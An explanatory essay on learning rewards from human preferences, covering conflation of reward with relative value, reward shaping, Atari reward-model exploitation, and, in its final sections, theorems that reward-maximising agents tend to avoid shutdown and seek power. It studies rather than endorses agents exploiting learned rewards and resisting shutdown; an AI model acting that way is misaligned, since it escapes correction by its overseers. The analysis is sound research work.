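"Worst" is relative too. The theorem places the agent at the bottom of whatever range the environment allows. With M = 1000 and ε = 0.001, that range is only from −1 to 0.997. (Other misalignment proofs define catastrophe differently.)

### The geometry of the feasible frequencies

The jump in the table is an example of the corner-to-corner switch, which happens because the average reward is linear in the state frequencies. We can draw it here because the three frequencies add up to one, which makes each policy a point in an equilateral triangle. The corners represent spending all the time in the common state (bottom left), at the instrumental goal (bottom right) or at the terminal goal (top).

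Policies can reach only a thin triangle along the bottom of the large one. Two of its corners are the bottom corners of the large triangle, since the agent can stay in either of those states forever. Its third corner is the best policy, at 15/17, 1/17 and 1/17. That corner is only 1/17 of the way up, because the agent can't spend more than 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal.

The sliver's upper right edge runs from the best policy to the policy of staying at the instrumental goal. Points between these ends represent agents that always move out of the common state and stay at the instrumental goal for an average of L steps per visit. Their true average reward is (20 − L)/(16 + L). This is 19/17 for the best policy, where L = 1, falls to zero at L = 20, and approaches −1 as L grows without bound.

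We can draw any reward as an arrow pointing in the direction in which the average rises fastest. To maximise the average, the agent goes as far as possible in that direction without leaving the sliver. The agent chooses between the two ends of the upper right edge by picking the one toward which the arrow tilts from the edge's perpendicular.

For M = 20, the true reward points about 2.4 degrees to the left of straight up. Because the sliver is so flat, the perpendicular is nearly upright, about 3.2 degrees to the right. Relative value points about 54 degrees to the right. Conflation tilts the reward arrow towards relative value. A tilt of 5.6 degrees is enough to cross the perpendicular and send the agent to the wrong corner. With M = 1000 and ε = 0.001, a tenth of a degree is enough.

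### What makes an environment vulnerable

Marklund and colleagues expect the same thing to happen in more complicated environments that share two properties with this one. The first (P1) is that some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often. The second (P2) is that some states have high relative value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

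We can test these by changing the example. Suppose ε were 1, so that the agent left the common state at once. It would reach the terminal goal every third step, and P1 would fail. With M = 20, no degree of conflation would then keep the agent at the instrumental goal, even if the proxy were relative value itself. Or suppose the agent could not stay at the instrumental goal, and so could not visit it often. Its only alternative to cycling would be to stay in the common state, which the proxy would never favour.

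The last part of P2, about reward well below average, determines how much harm the person suffers. If the reward at the instrumental goal were +1 instead of −1, the agent would get stuck there even more easily, at a degree of about 0.014, but its average reward would be 1, when the best available was 1.24. Most of the damage in the original example comes from the instrumental goal being unpleasant in itself.

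Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem about environments with P1 and P2 to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of the true reward and relative value. They still expect anticipated reward to heavily influence the learned reward.

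The example does not require the strict definition to hold. A lemma in the extended version shows that the agent ends up stuck whenever the proxy at the instrumental goal is higher than at the common state and higher than the average over the rest of the cycle, whatever the reason. With M = 20 and the other rewards correct, any error that raises the proxy at the instrumental goal from −1 to just above 1.25 is enough, whether it comes from conflation or a typing mistake. Conflation gives a reason to expect errors in this direction at this kind of state, because people do think well of states that lead somewhere good. Whether learned rewards contain value in this way is a separate, empirical question.

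### Does the result depend on averaging?

The example doesn't depend much on the human judging policies by their long-run average reward. The lowest possible average is −1, which is the reward at the instrumental goal. Because no other state has a reward that low, going there and staying is also the worst policy for a human who discounts future reward, whatever discount factor above zero she uses. With a factor of 0.9 and an agent that starts at the instrumental goal, staying there has a value of −10 to her, and always moving has a value of about 24.4. Someone who thinks people don't rank policies by long-run averages would still have to agree that this agent has gone badly wrong.

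Averaging matters much more as the agent's objective. Take the proxy with M/20 at the instrumental goal, let ε be close to zero, and suppose that an agent with discount factor γ is already at the instrumental goal. Staying for ever is worth

$$\frac{M}{20}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

Moving on is worth M/20 now and γM on the next step. It is worth practically nothing after that, because the agent will be in the common state for a very long time. Staying is worth more only if γ is above 0.95. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth 0.5M and moving on is worth 0.95M, so the agent moves on and collects the terminal reward, as the person would want, even though its proxy is just as wrong as before.

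An agent that maximises average reward has no such threshold. It stays whenever ε is below 1/19, because it will give up any one-time reward, however large, for a permanently higher reward rate.

The same calculation applies to the conflated proxy. When M is very large and ε is very small, as the theorem requires, conflation of degree β keeps a discounting agent at the instrumental goal only if its discount factor is above roughly 1 − β. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 never gets stuck in this example when the degree is below 0.01, however extreme M and ε are. With M = 1000, ε = 0.001 and a degree of 0.005, for instance, this agent moves on, while an averaging agent stays at the instrumental goal. The theorem's claim about arbitrarily slight conflation therefore fails for any fixed discount factor below one.

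That is a weakness in the theorem as a prediction about agents that discount, but it provides little safety. At a degree of 0.05 in the same environment, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 also gets stuck.

A deadline doesn't help much either. Suppose an agent adds up the M/20 proxy, without discounting, over a fixed number of steps that it knows in advance. With ε close to zero, it will stay at the instrumental goal until one step remains and then move on to collect M. The person gets the terminal reward once, after losing 1 per step for the whole run. The agent's patience is enough to keep it at the instrumental goal, even with a finite horizon.

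### Rewarding progress without changing the ranking

Developers of reinforcement learning agents often want to reward progress, because an agent whose only reward is rare and distant learns slowly. This practice, called reward shaping, has a history of going wrong. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020) recall a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave an extra reward to an agent learning to ride a bicycle, and the agent learned to ride in circles. Marklund and colleagues explain that the extra reward was for moving closer to the goal, and that the agent could keep collecting it without arriving.

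Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe way to do this in 1999. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its usual reward. As Jiang and colleagues note, the 1999 proof that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged was for discounted problems and for tasks that end.

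For an agent that maximises the average, we can set γ to 1. The bonuses over T steps then add up to

$$\big[\Phi(S_1)-\Phi(S_0)\big] + \big[\Phi(S_2)-\Phi(S_1)\big] + \cdots + \big[\Phi(S_T)-\Phi(S_{T-1})\big] = \Phi(S_T)-\Phi(S_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to the difference between the potentials at the two ends. With finitely many states, this difference is bounded, so it goes to zero when divided by T as T grows. Every policy therefore has the same long-run average reward as before, and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

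The discounted case is similar. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping changes the discounted total by γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(S<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(S<sub>0</sub>). As T grows, the first term vanishes, and the second is the same for every policy that starts in the same state.

In the three-state example, suppose the designer wants to signal to the agent how useful the instrumental goal is, and uses relative value as the potential. Moving from the common state to the instrumental goal then adds a bonus of 16.8, going on to the terminal goal adds 2.1, and returning to the common state subtracts 18.9, so the bonuses over a full cycle sum to zero. Staying at the instrumental goal adds no bonus, so the average reward for staying there is still −1.

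A conflated proxy rewards the agent on every step it spends at the instrumental goal. At a degree of 0.15, relative value adds about 2.5 per step, and the agent never has to give any of it back. This distinguishes a conflated reward from shaping, which leaves the expected total reward around any loop unchanged, as *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes. Staying put is the shortest possible loop, and a bonus that depends only on the current state changes that loop's total unless the bonus is zero. Making a conflated reward small therefore doesn't turn it into harmless shaping.

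Shaping with relative value also makes the problem very easy to learn. Once the bonuses are added to the true reward, the best policy's move has an expected reward of 1.12 in every state. Staying gives 0 in the common state and −1 at the instrumental goal, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly in both states.

Subtracting the best average from this shaped reward gives the optimal advantage, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others (2024) studied it as a proxy and noted that it preserves optimal policies. But when Knox and others used a learned approximation of the optimal advantage as the reward, agents that maximised that reward did poorly in a set of tasks with an end. So preserving optimal policies seems to require nearly exact cancellation.

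Jiang and colleagues applied reward shaping to agents that maximise average reward. In one example, a cleaning robot earns reward for finding trash, which is more likely to appear where there are people. The designer advises the robot always to keep a human in view. This advice can help the robot find trash, but it would be a bad goal, because a robot that followed it strictly would let trash pile up in empty rooms. Jiang and colleagues convert such advice into a potential that depends on actions as well as states. The simple telescoping argument doesn't cover every policy for such potentials, so they prove instead that the original best policy can be recovered from the values the agent learns.

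In tests of the method on three tasks with no end, the shaped agents learned faster than agents with no advice. When the advice was imperfect, the shaped agents still learned the best policy, while agents that were forbidden to go against the advice did not. The tasks were few and simulated, but the results are fairly direct evidence that an agent can use information about means without coming to pursue them as ends.

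The method relies on the designer knowing which part of the reward is guidance. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, whereas the guidance in current systems often changes during training. A more basic problem is that a reward learned from people's choices may be a single number for each state, with no label to separate what people want for its own sake from what they want because of where they expect the state to lead.

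## Montezuma's Revenge: learning a long-run ranking from short clips

In the three-state example, we wrote down the proxy reward. In practice, a program often learns it from people's choices. Nobody can watch two policies run for ever, so people compare pairs of short clips. The program then has to infer the long-run ranking from judgments about a few seconds of behaviour, and whether it gets the ranking right depends on what people have in mind when they choose.

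### The agent on the ladder

Marklund and colleagues' best-known real example of means treated as ends comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. They describe the agent climbing to the top rung and staying there indefinitely because its learned reward was high at that spot.

The agent comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent began by imitating an expert's recorded play. As it practised, an annotator compared pairs of 25-step clips from its games, each about 1.7 seconds long. The annotator marked one clip as better, called them equal, or set the pair aside as impossible to compare. A neural network learned from these labels to assign a reward to each screen, and the agent trained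 on that reward. The annotator then compared clips of its new behaviour. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps, so the annotator judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip scored higher in the game. This let the researchers run many experiments and check the learned reward against the true one. In other runs they hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcome visible in the clips.

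With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. But when the researchers froze a finished reward network and trained a new agent on it from scratch, the new agent did much worse than the original in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. The researchers saw persistent exploitation of the reward network only when it was frozen. An annotator who kept labelling during training could mark down a useless behaviour soon after the agent adopted it.

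Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder by anticipation: people expect the top of the ladder to lead to the key, so they prefer clips that get there, and the network learns this preference as reward. But this agent's labels most likely came from the program, which had no expectations about where ladders lead. Ibarz and colleagues never mention a ladder in their text, though it links to videos of agents exploiting frozen rewards. They took each frozen reward from the best of several runs, only one of which used human labels.

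Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation to imprecise timing instead. Each label applies to a whole clip, so if every clip in which the agent takes the key also shows it at the top of the ladder a moment earlier, the labels fit equally well whether the network puts the reward on the key or on the ladder. A clip of the agent standing on the ladder and earning nothing would distinguish the two, but an agent that is playing well has no reason to produce one. This case shows that a learned reward can end up on the step before the goal and that an agent may then stop there, but it is weak evidence that human foresight put the reward there.

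The runs with human labels are better evidence for that. Human labels gave clearly worse results than the program's labels in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent was sometimes better off dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Both cases look like conflation, although there was only one run per game to examine and 5% to 10% of the labels were mistakes. Montezuma's Revenge is harder to classify. The contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. They may have seen death as an obstacle to getting the key, or just disliked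 it.

None of these agents maximised a long-run average. They discounted rewards by 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps (under seven seconds) away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one. Marklund and colleagues also say that the game ends once the agent completes the level, so the agent can't revisit the goal. But Ibarz and colleagues hid the ends of games from the agent and treated play as one continuous episode, so it could presumably fetch the key again after starting over. This is closer to the three-state example, where the agent can always return to the terminal goal, but only slowly.

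### Three models of what people compare

Marklund and colleagues imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. The assistant can't tell from this choice alone whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case it should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

To learn a reward from choices, a program needs a model of how the reward produces those choices. Three models have been prominent in this literature. Each gives a clip a score, and the probability of choosing one clip over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A clip is chosen with probability 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 95% if its score is higher by 3.

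| Model | Score of a clip that runs from s<sub>0</sub> to s<sub>T</sub> |
|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards earned during the clip, added up |
| Cumulative advantage | The advantages of the actions in the clip, added up |
| Bootstrapped return | The rewards earned during the clip, plus V(s<sub>T</sub>), the value the person attaches to where it ends |

Partial return is the standard model, and Ibarz and colleagues used it. Cumulative advantage uses the optimal advantage from the previous section, so the best action scores zero and any other action scores less. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed this model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, in terms of regret, which is cumulative advantage with the sign reversed. Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return, with a value function V that expresses the person's beliefs about the future,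 even if those beliefs are wrong.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash in the first hasn't happened yet. Under the other two models, the preference also depends on what is about to happen.

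When actions have deterministic outcomes, the other two models are closely related. If V is the value under the best policy, a clip's cumulative advantage equals its bootstrapped return minus the value of its starting state. Both models therefore predict the same choices between two clips that start in the same state. They differ in what a program infers from those choices when the person is mistaken about the world.

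Marklund and Van Roy show this with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 per step. In clip A, it takes one step away from the treasure, to the left edge of a grid. In clip B, it takes two steps towards the treasure. For illustration, suppose the row has ten cells, with the robot starting in the second and the treasure in the tenth. After clip A, the robot needs nine more steps, for a total of ten. After clip B, it needs six more, for a total of eight. Someone who knows the grid prefers B because its total reward is higher by 2.

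Now suppose the person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She thinks that one more step after clip A will bring it to the treasure, for a total of two. After clip B, she thinks the quickest way is to turn back and go through the left edge, for a total of six. She prefers A by 4, although she wants exactly what the first person wants. (Partial return favours A whatever anyone believes, because it has fewer steps.)

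A program that models the grid without wrapping must account for her preference for moves to the left. If it fits cumulative advantage and assumes that her beliefs are correct, it has to infer a large reward on the left. An agent trained on that reward would walk to the left edge and keep pushing against the wall. If the program fits bootstrapped return, it can instead assign a high value to the left edge and keep the reward in its correct location.

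Marklund and Van Roy work out which combinations, given unlimited data of the right kind, recover a reward that ranks policies as the person does. For the middle row of the table, they assume the program is given the environment's true dynamics.

| How the person chooses | Program fits partial return | Program fits cumulative advantage | Program fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
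| Cumulative advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does best because it includes partial return as a special case, in which V is zero everywhere. It can't correct for false beliefs when someone chooses by cumulative advantage, because those beliefs are already built into the advantage of each action.

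### When a program learns value as reward

The bottom-left entry in the table matters most for the misalignment argument, because fitting partial return is common practice. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a case in which the program learns the person's value function and treats it as the reward.

In this case each comparison shows two single steps from the same state s, one leading to state a and the other to state b. The person scores them by bootstrapped return, as r(s) + V(a) and r(s) + V(b). The program adds up its estimated reward r̂ over both states in each clip, which gives r̂(s) + r̂(a) and r̂(s) + r̂(b). The shared first terms cancel. With unlimited data, the best fit reproduces the person's choice probabilities exactly, and a logistic function gives different probabilities for different gaps, so

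$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = V(a) - V(b)$$

If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant. In the terms of the previous section, the degree of conflation is 1. This holds even if V is inaccurate. If the person believes that the grid wraps around, the program learns that belief as a reward.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example, for a person whose V is the correct relative value. An agent that maximises the long-run average of the learned reward then stays at the instrumental goal and earns the worst possible true average of −1, provided that

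$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

With ε = 1/15, M only has to exceed about 1.08. The journey to the terminal goal is only worth making if M is above 1, so when ε is this small the theorem covers nearly every version of the example in which the journey is worthwhile. Theorem 1 requires an extreme environment because it applies even when the conflation is slight, whereas here the conflation is total.

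The result doesn't depend much on the assumption of unlimited data. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the instrumental goal is worth 16.8 more than the common state. A person who chooses by bootstrapped return would pick the step into the common state only about once in 19 million comparisons, so the gap couldn't be measured from any realistic dataset. But the agent gets stuck as long as the program estimates this gap to be above about 0.14 and estimates the gap between the two goals correctly. The gap between the goals is easy to estimate because the person picks the terminal goal about 89% of the time.

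The choice of clips is a more serious limitation. The person's score for a clip includes the reward of only the starting state. Both clips start in the same state, so that reward cancels and her choices depend on V alone. Fitting bootstrapped return to the same comparisons wouldn't recover r either, so we can't attribute the failure to the partial return model alone.

Longer clips contain more information about reward. Marklund and colleagues say that the program then learns a mixture of reward and value and that severe misalignment still follows, but they don't prove this, and it depends on the environment. Consider clips in which the agent stays in one state for all n steps. The person's score is n − 1 times the reward of that state plus its value, while the program's score is n times its estimated reward. Matching them gives

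$$\hat r(s) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,r(s) + \frac{1}{n}\,V(s)$$

up to a constant, which is conflation of degree 1/n. For clips of 25 steps, like those in the Atari experiments, the degree is 0.04. If the whole learned reward had that degree, an agent in the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 would behave exactly as the person wants, since the switching point there is about 0.126. With M = 1000 and ε = 0.001 it would get stuck, and the clips would have to be about 500 steps long to prevent that. Real clips pass through several states, so 1/n is only a rough guide.

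Comparing two clips that end in the same state also removes the value term altogether. Whatever the person believes, V(s<sub>T</sub>) is the same for both clips and cancels, leaving only a difference in reward. Marklund and Van Roy credit this observation to Knox and colleagues and find in simulations that using such pairs speeds up learning. The researcher has to find these pairs, which is easy in a small grid and much harder in a large environment.

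### From clips to endless behaviour

Even if we recovered r from clips, we still wouldn't know how a person ranks policies that run forever. Marklund and Van Roy connect r to that ranking with two axioms. They describe an endless future by a lottery, a probability distribution over infinite trajectories. Running a policy in an MDP produces such a lottery.

The first axiom, reward representation, requires that some reward function r expresses the person's preferences between lotteries. Lotteries are ranked by long-run average reward, with relative value breaking ties, so the theory assumes rather than proves that people rank endless futures this way.

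The second axiom, alignment, connects clips to lotteries. Under it, the person imagines how events continue after a clip, following some policy and some table of transition probabilities. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that starts with that clip and continues in the imagined way. The imagined policy doesn't have to be the best one, and the transition probabilities don't have to be correct. But the long-run share of time spent in each state must not depend on where the continuation starts.

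The Alignment Theorem shows that, under these axioms, some pair of functions r and V represents the person's choices between clips by bootstrapped return. It also shows that for any such pair, r expresses her preferences between endless lotteries. A program that found such a pair from enough clips could therefore use r to rank whole policies.

The proof of the first part is short. Take two clips and continue both in the imagined way. Their long-run averages are equal, since the start makes no difference to the long-run frequencies. The comparison therefore comes down to the tie-breaker. The relative value of a clip with its continuation is

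$$\big[r(s_0)-\bar r\big] + \cdots + \big[r(s_{T-1})-\bar r\big] + V(s_T)$$

where r̄ is the long-run average of the imagined future and V is its relative value. (Marklund and Van Roy let the reward depend on actions too, which changes nothing here.) This is a bootstrapped return with r − r̄ as the reward, which ranks endless policies exactly as r does.

The second part is to show that the choices determine the reward up to scale and shift. They compare two clips with the same end state, so that V cancels. One clip repeats a single step many times, and the other mixes the best and worst steps at random in some proportion. If two candidate rewards placed the repeated step at different fractions of the way from the worst step to the best, some proportion would lie between those fractions. For long enough clips, the two rewards would then predict opposite choices. Long clips thus replace the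 gambles in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, with shares of time in place of probabilities.

The condition on the imagined future is essential. In the example of the machine that might be scrapped after its commissioning test, clips that end with the machine working and clips that end with it scrapped lead to futures with different average rewards. The difference in total reward between those futures grows without limit, so no finite V could represent it and no finite reward during a clip could make up for it.

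The alignment axiom also excludes some people the theory should cover. Someone who judges clips by partial return sets V to zero everywhere. Unless all rewards are equal, this is inconsistent with imagining that the process continues after the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy work around this by adding a fictitious state to the model, where nothing of interest happens, and treating such a person as if she imagined every clip continuing there.

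The approach was tested on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the grid, while the other believed it wrapped around. Both chose between three-state clips by bootstrapped return, and a program fitted both r and V to their choices. It recovered the reward they shared from either person's choices, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying one person's values by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower. The simulation shows that the method works when the choice model is correct, but it doesn't test whether real people choose that way.

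### What people chose in a delivery task

Knox and colleagues collected choices from people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They taught the participants a game in which a van makes a delivery on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move cost $1 on an ordinary road and $2 on brick. A roadblock cost an extra $1, and a coin earned $1. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip.

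After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people. Because the researchers had taught participants the true reward, they could check how well each model predicted the choices. They measured this by the average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better.

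| Model | Loss on choices not used for fitting |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret did best, but its loss of 0.57 is roughly what we would get by giving each person's actual answer a probability of 57%. The equivalent figure is 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. The loss is this high partly because participants could answer that the clips were equally good, and no model here can get a loss below 0.69 on such an answer. Even so, most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

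A second test shows more directly that people look beyond the clip. The researchers took pairs with the same difference in partial return, so partial return couldn't explain variation in people's choices. The choices still followed the change in value from the start of each clip to its end, with rank correlations of at least 0.3 in both groups that had enough data.

The main comparison doesn't include bootstrapped return. Because the game is deterministic, regret and bootstrapped return differ only in whether the value of the starting state counts. The finding that the future matters supports both, so we can't tell from it whether people were comparing each clip with the best possible play or just judging how good the situation was at the end.

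The regret model also led to better policies, though mainly when data was scarce. With about 180 choices or more, both models produced nearly optimal policies every time. With between about 18 and 90, the regret model produced them more often. The researchers had gathered some of the clips specifically to help the partial return model, and without those clips it did worse than a van driving at random.

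### What choices between clips leave open

People's choices also depend on how the researcher asks for them. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either how good a decision was or how desirable its outcome was, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. Someone who sees a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket could reasonably prefer it for the prize or reject it because buying the ticket was a bad decision. Instructions may not be enough to control this. Ibarz and colleagues told their contractors to judge only the visible outcome, but the contractors still rewarded promising exploration. So if people choose differently after new training or a new screen layout, what they want may not have changed.

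Some facts about a person's goals may not show up in her choices. Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who reliably prefers the clip with the higher partial return will rank winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, so her choices between single steps would be identical. The logistic model avoids this problem by inferring the strength of a preference from how often people choose inconsistently, and Marklund and Van Roy's proof avoids it by using very long clips.

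Under partial return, adding a constant to every reward also doesn't change which of two equally long clips a person is predicted to prefer. The constant is harmless if all policies run forever, but the delivery task ends. If each step earned a dollar instead of costing one, the best policy would be to avoid the destination and keep driving. Knox and colleagues report that partial return performed catastrophically in tasks of this kind until they added a correction. Choices between equally long clips therefore may not show whether a person wants the process to continue.

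The largest gap is that the delivery task doesn't show whether people's own goals take the form of a long-run average over unlimited time. The researchers set the reward and told participants to maximise the van's total earnings on a trip with an end, so the participants' choices are evidence about how people judge a clip when they know the goal.

Better clip comparisons still wouldn't show whether someone ranks policies by long-run average, because under the alignment axiom every pair of clips leads to futures with the same long-run average. An owner who dislikes long-run risk might rank policies by the expected square root of the average that the machine ends up earning, and use relative value only to break ties. When she compares clips, she imagines futures that are certain to have the same average, so the square root makes no difference. She therefore makes the same choices as an owner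 who ranks policies by the long-run average. But the two owners differ when choosing between a machine that is certain to average 0.7 and one that has a 0.7 probability of working for ever, averaging 1, and is otherwise scrapped, averaging 0. The owner who ranks by long-run average is indifferent. The risk-averse owner takes the certain machine, because the square root of 0.7 is about 0.84 and the gamble is worth only 0.7 to her. A program that learned r perfectly from their clip comparisons couldn't distinguish the two owners.

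## Shutdown and catastrophe: misalignment proofs with other assumptions about preference

We can't learn from choices between clips whether people rank endless policies by their long-run average, so it matters how much of the theory of misalignment assumes they do. One well-known result uses the average without mentioning human preferences. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many MDPs, under most rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward has a reason to avoid being shut down.

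### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

Suppose a robot is in its dock when someone comes to switch it off for good. It can comply, or it can leave through a corridor that leads to a kitchen, a library and a workshop, where nobody can switch it off. It can stay in any of the three rooms or move between them, but it can't linger in the corridor or return to the dock.

The robot's long-run average reward depends only on how it eventually spends its time. If it keeps moving between rooms, it earns a weighted average of their rewards, which is never higher than the reward for staying in the best room. So only four long-run outcomes can be strictly best: being off, or staying in one of the three rooms.

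Take six different numbers and assign them to the six states in every possible order, which gives 720 reward functions. The rewards of the dock and the corridor don't affect the average. Off has the highest reward of the four endings in a quarter of the orders, or 180. In the other 540, a robot that maximises its average reward avoids being switched off.

Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards between states. If a reward makes off the best ending, exchanging the rewards of off and the kitchen makes the kitchen best. Different rewards stay different after the swap, so at least as many orders favour the kitchen as favour off, and the library and workshop add more orders in which the robot stays on. The general result requires that the long-run state frequencies available on one side include a relabelled copy of those on the other, and share no states with the remaining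 options. The theorem guarantees a majority but doesn't give its size.

In this count, off is like any other ending. The library is also best in only a quarter of the orders, so the robot usually won't settle there either. But it can pass through the library on its way to the kitchen, and once it is off it can't go anywhere else. If people always switched the robot back on after a week and returned it to the dock with the same choices, a single shutdown wouldn't lower its long-run average reward, because one week has no effect on that average.

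Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a state's power by the best value an agent can get from it, averaged over many possible rewards. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. For a robot that doesn't discount, each room has a power of 3/4, the expected highest of three draws. They also apply the shutdown argument to the game Pac-Man, where moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and other moves keep thousands of endings available. Most rewards on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's score.

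The result depends on the robot's patience. A robot that cared only about its next step would compare off with the corridor and prefer each in 360 of the 720 orders. Turner and colleagues also have theorems for discounting agents, but those require much closer symmetry between the options because the states along the way also count. For our robot, Blackwell's result implies that a patient enough discounter makes the same choice as an averager under all 720 rewards.

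In this theorem, the agent maximises the long-run average reward. That average does not indicate what people prefer, or even whether they would mind the robot staying on.

### Can permutations predict what an agent will do?

Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, saying that average-maximising agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The main objection is that designers don't choose rewards by shuffling numbers. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A count over permutations shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. If the robot's designer wants it to comply and gives the off state the highest reward, the 540 reward orderings in which it refuses are irrelevant.

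Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. A defender can add that designers may find it hard to exercise good judgement. If being switched off is the robot's best ending, it will prefer to be switched off before it has done any work. A designer who wants it to work until asked to stop needs a state that records whether anyone has asked, and a reward that depends on that record. This is a fair reply, but it relies on rewards being difficult to write, which the permutation argument doesn't show. Thorstad accepts that choosing the right reward might be difficult and asks for an argument that it is.

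He also points out that avoiding shutdown falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorem supports a claim about keeping options open, and it would take a further argument to show that agents pursue this goal far enough to cause a catastrophe.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, address a different weakness, that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal. They consider decision-makers ranging from optimal to random and find that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a parameter such as the reward can redirect their choices. The tendency to seek power therefore depends less on perfect maximisation, but predicting it still requires an assumption about which parameter settings designers will choose.

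Turner has since criticized the original result. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the result, he says the post's narrow technical claims are correct but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in reinforcement learning. The counting argument is sound, but it is weak evidence about any particular trained system.

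### When the steps towards shutdown earn reward

Marklund and colleagues describe another way an agent could come to resist shutdown. If a person wants the agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful, and a proxy that conflates reward with relative value may reward them. The agent could then stay on to keep taking those steps.

In the usual argument, the agent can have a goal unrelated to shutdown, such as fetching coffee, and it resists being turned off because it could then no longer fetch coffee. Here the agent stays on to earn reward that comes from the person's wish to turn it off. Marklund and colleagues describe this agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That seems slightly inaccurate, since the proxy rewards the preparatory steps, and staying on is still a means of repeating them.

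They give this argument informally, and it doesn't follow from their definition of conflation in the most obvious model. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step while the agent is off and 0 otherwise. Shutdown takes two moves, from working to ready and from ready to off. The best average is 1, and each step before shutdown falls short of it by 1, so the relative values are −2 for working, −1 for ready and 0 for off. With a degree of conflation β, the proxy is

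| State | True reward | Relative value | Conflated proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | −2 | −2β |
| Ready | 0 | −1 | −β |
| Off | 1 | 0 | 1 − β |

The proxy is exactly 1 higher for off than for ready at every degree of conflation, so an agent that maximises its average shuts down, as the person wants. The proxy is higher for ready than for working, but off has both the highest reward and the highest relative value, so no blend of the two is higher for any other state.

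The agent stays on only if something else goes wrong. For example, it might stop collecting reward once it is off, perhaps because its designers treat shutdown as the end of the process. Suppose we also add 1 to the proxy in every state, which wouldn't change the ranking of policies that all run forever. Staying ready now earns 1 − β per step for as long as the agent stays on, while being off earns nothing. For β below 1, the agent stays on, and it would do so even without conflation. A reward learned from clips of equal length could easily have this constant wrong.

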